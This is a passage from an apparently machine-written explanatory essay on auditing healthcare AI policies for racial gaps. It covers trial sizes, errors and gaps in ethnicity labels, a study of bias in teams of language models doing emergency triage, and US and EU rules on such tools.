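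The source of each number needs to be clear. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Care Management* (2025) uses a useful format, reporting results by group with 95% intervals and comparing each group with the largest one. But the results are rewards observed in the stored records, so they describe how groups fared under past care and can't show what the new policy would do to the gap.

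A hospital can next run the policy silently, generating recommendations for current patients that staff don't see. This reveals missing data and changes in the patient population, but patients still receive existing care, so their outcomes don't show the policy's effect on health. Measuring that effect requires using the policy, ideally in a randomised trial.

Even a fairly large trial can miss a widening gap. Suppose 1,000 patients get the new policy and 1,000 get usual care, with 100 minority patients in each arm, and about 70% of patients do well. The estimated change in the gap would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. If the policy widened the gap by 10 points, the trial would detect it only about three times in ten. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take roughly 7,000 patients in each arm. Recruiting equal numbers from both groups would cut the margin from 13 points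 to 8 with no extra patients.

Zhao also wants monitoring to continue after launch, with agreed responses such as withdrawing the policy if results change. A single check at launch can't rule out later harm, because retraining on the policy's own records can widen a gap that was too small to notice at first.

### When group labels are missing or wrong

To audit a policy by group, a hospital needs to know which group each patient belongs to. Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose 80% of 900 majority patients recover and 60% of 100 minority patients do, but the records list 20 of the minority patients as majority and 45 of the majority patients as minority. The recovery rate is then 67.2% for the recorded minority and 79.5% for the recorded majority, so the hospital measures a gap of about 12 points instead of the real 20.

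This calculation assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to recovery. If ethnicity is missing mainly for people who arrive unconscious, the patients with labels are healthier than the rest. The measured gap could then be too large or too small, even if the hospital leaves out everyone without a label.

A hospital can at least work out how much the missing labels could matter. Say 48 of 80 patients labelled as minority recovered, or 60%. Another 40 patients have no label, and 28 of them recovered. If the only minority patients among the 40 were the 12 who didn't recover, the minority's true recovery rate would be 48/92, or 52%. If the only minority patients were the 28 who recovered, the rate would be 76/108, or 70%. If the gap looks unacceptable anywhere in that range, the hospital has a good reason to collect more labels.

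Another option is to estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses. This gives each patient a probability of belonging to each group. An audit should use these probabilities directly, because assigning everyone to their most likely group adds errors. The estimates can still mislead, because minority patients who live in mostly White areas are easy to misclassify and their health may differ from that of other minority patients. Asking a random sample of patients their ethnicity is more reliable but limits precision. A survey of 500 patients that included 50 minority patients would estimate the minority's recovery rate to within about 13 percentage points.

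A hospital without race labels can compare results by neighbourhood, language or type of insurance, or look at how the worst-off quarter of patients fares. Clustering patients by their results, as EQPO does, may also find people the policy serves badly. None of these methods can rule out a racial gap, because patients from one racial group may be spread across all the neighbourhoods or clusters.

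A hospital can test a language model more directly, using paired cases like those in the pain study by Young and Matthews. The hospital doesn't need to know any real patient's ethnicity to do this.

### Checking the parts of a system separately

*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) used this test on teams of language models. The researchers took 120 real emergency cases and wrote versions of each that were identical except for a word such as "Black" or "White". Each team had five copies of the same model, which first answered separately, then revised their answers over two rounds after reading some of the others' decisions. A final step combined the five answers into one. The researchers tried five models and four arrangements of who could read whose answers, and ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

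The main result was triage level, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In all 20 combinations, the team assigned the Black version a more urgent level on average, by 0.02 to 0.07 of a level. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to moving one patient in twenty to the next more urgent level. The gap is small compared with the models' errors, as individual answers differed from the real triage level by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average. But it was consistent, with 57 of the 60 runs favouring the Black version, 3 showing no gap, and none favouring the White version.

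Several ordinary checks would have missed this. The models were about equally accurate on both versions. The researchers also asked two of the models to explain their decisions. In cases where the team's decision differed between versions, none of the 1,983 explanations mentioned race. Each patient's record looked reasonable by itself, and the difference appeared only when someone compared the two versions.

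Testing each model separately with paired cases would have shown the direction of the bias, because the models already favoured the Black version before they discussed the cases, but it would not have shown the size of the team's gap. Discussion enlarged the gap in 12 combinations, shrank it in 7 and left it unchanged in one, and no arrangement worked best for every model. Some of these changes are too small to mean much. Each combination produced 360 pairs of decisions, so a one-level change in a single pair moves the average by 0.003, as much as some of the reported increases.

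The attempted fixes had very different results:

| Change | Effect on the triage gap |
|---|---|
| Tell the final step to ignore race | At most about 0.02, in either direction |
| Remove race from the final step's input | At most about 0.02, in either direction |
| Tell every copy and the final step to set aside stereotypes | Larger gap in 17 of 20 combinations |
| Remove race from every copy's input | No gap, by construction |

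Removing race at the final step did little because the five triage levels passed to that step already reflected race. Removing race from the start made the two versions of each test case identical, so their answers could not differ systematically, and accuracy stayed about the same. This works because the two versions differ in only one word. Real notes contain other clues to a patient's race, which would remain after that word was removed.

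Wang and colleagues prefer to give each copy a different version of the patient, so that the team has to reconcile them. They report that this reduced the gap by 67% to 94% when all the copies could read one another's answers. However, that figure measures disagreement between copies that were given the Black version and copies that were given the White version. The final step was given a version with no race, so the team made only one decision per case, which left no gap between patients to measure.

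The study is about language models with no further training, but its main lesson also applies to an RL policy used alongside a risk score, an alert list and a nurse. A hospital needs to measure the gap in the care patients ultimately receive, because adding up the gaps in the separate parts doesn't reliably give the overall gap.

### Who has to look?

In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in many health programmes. *SDOH Data as Health Care Data*, a legal analysis, explains that a Biden-era rule from 2024 applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include software and paper formulas used to assess patients, recommend care or review whether care is necessary. As issued, the rule called for organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as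 race as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. That wording fits a kidney formula with a race term better than a learned policy that does not use race as an input. The health department has since dropped the unequal-effects test that could have caught such a policy, and litigation and administrative changes have left the scope of Section 1557 unsettled.

*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) also describes federal requirements as narrowing. It offers the health-system leaders who decide which tools to buy an equity checklist to use before a purchase and sample contract clauses. A hospital could use such clauses to require a supplier to report results by patient group, even where no regulator requires it.

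The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places more of the duty on developers. AI that is part of a medical device needing outside certification counts as high-risk, and its developers must examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which addresses part of the labelling problem. The EU has since reopened the timetable for the high-risk rules, so a hospital buying a tool needs to check which duties already bind its developer.
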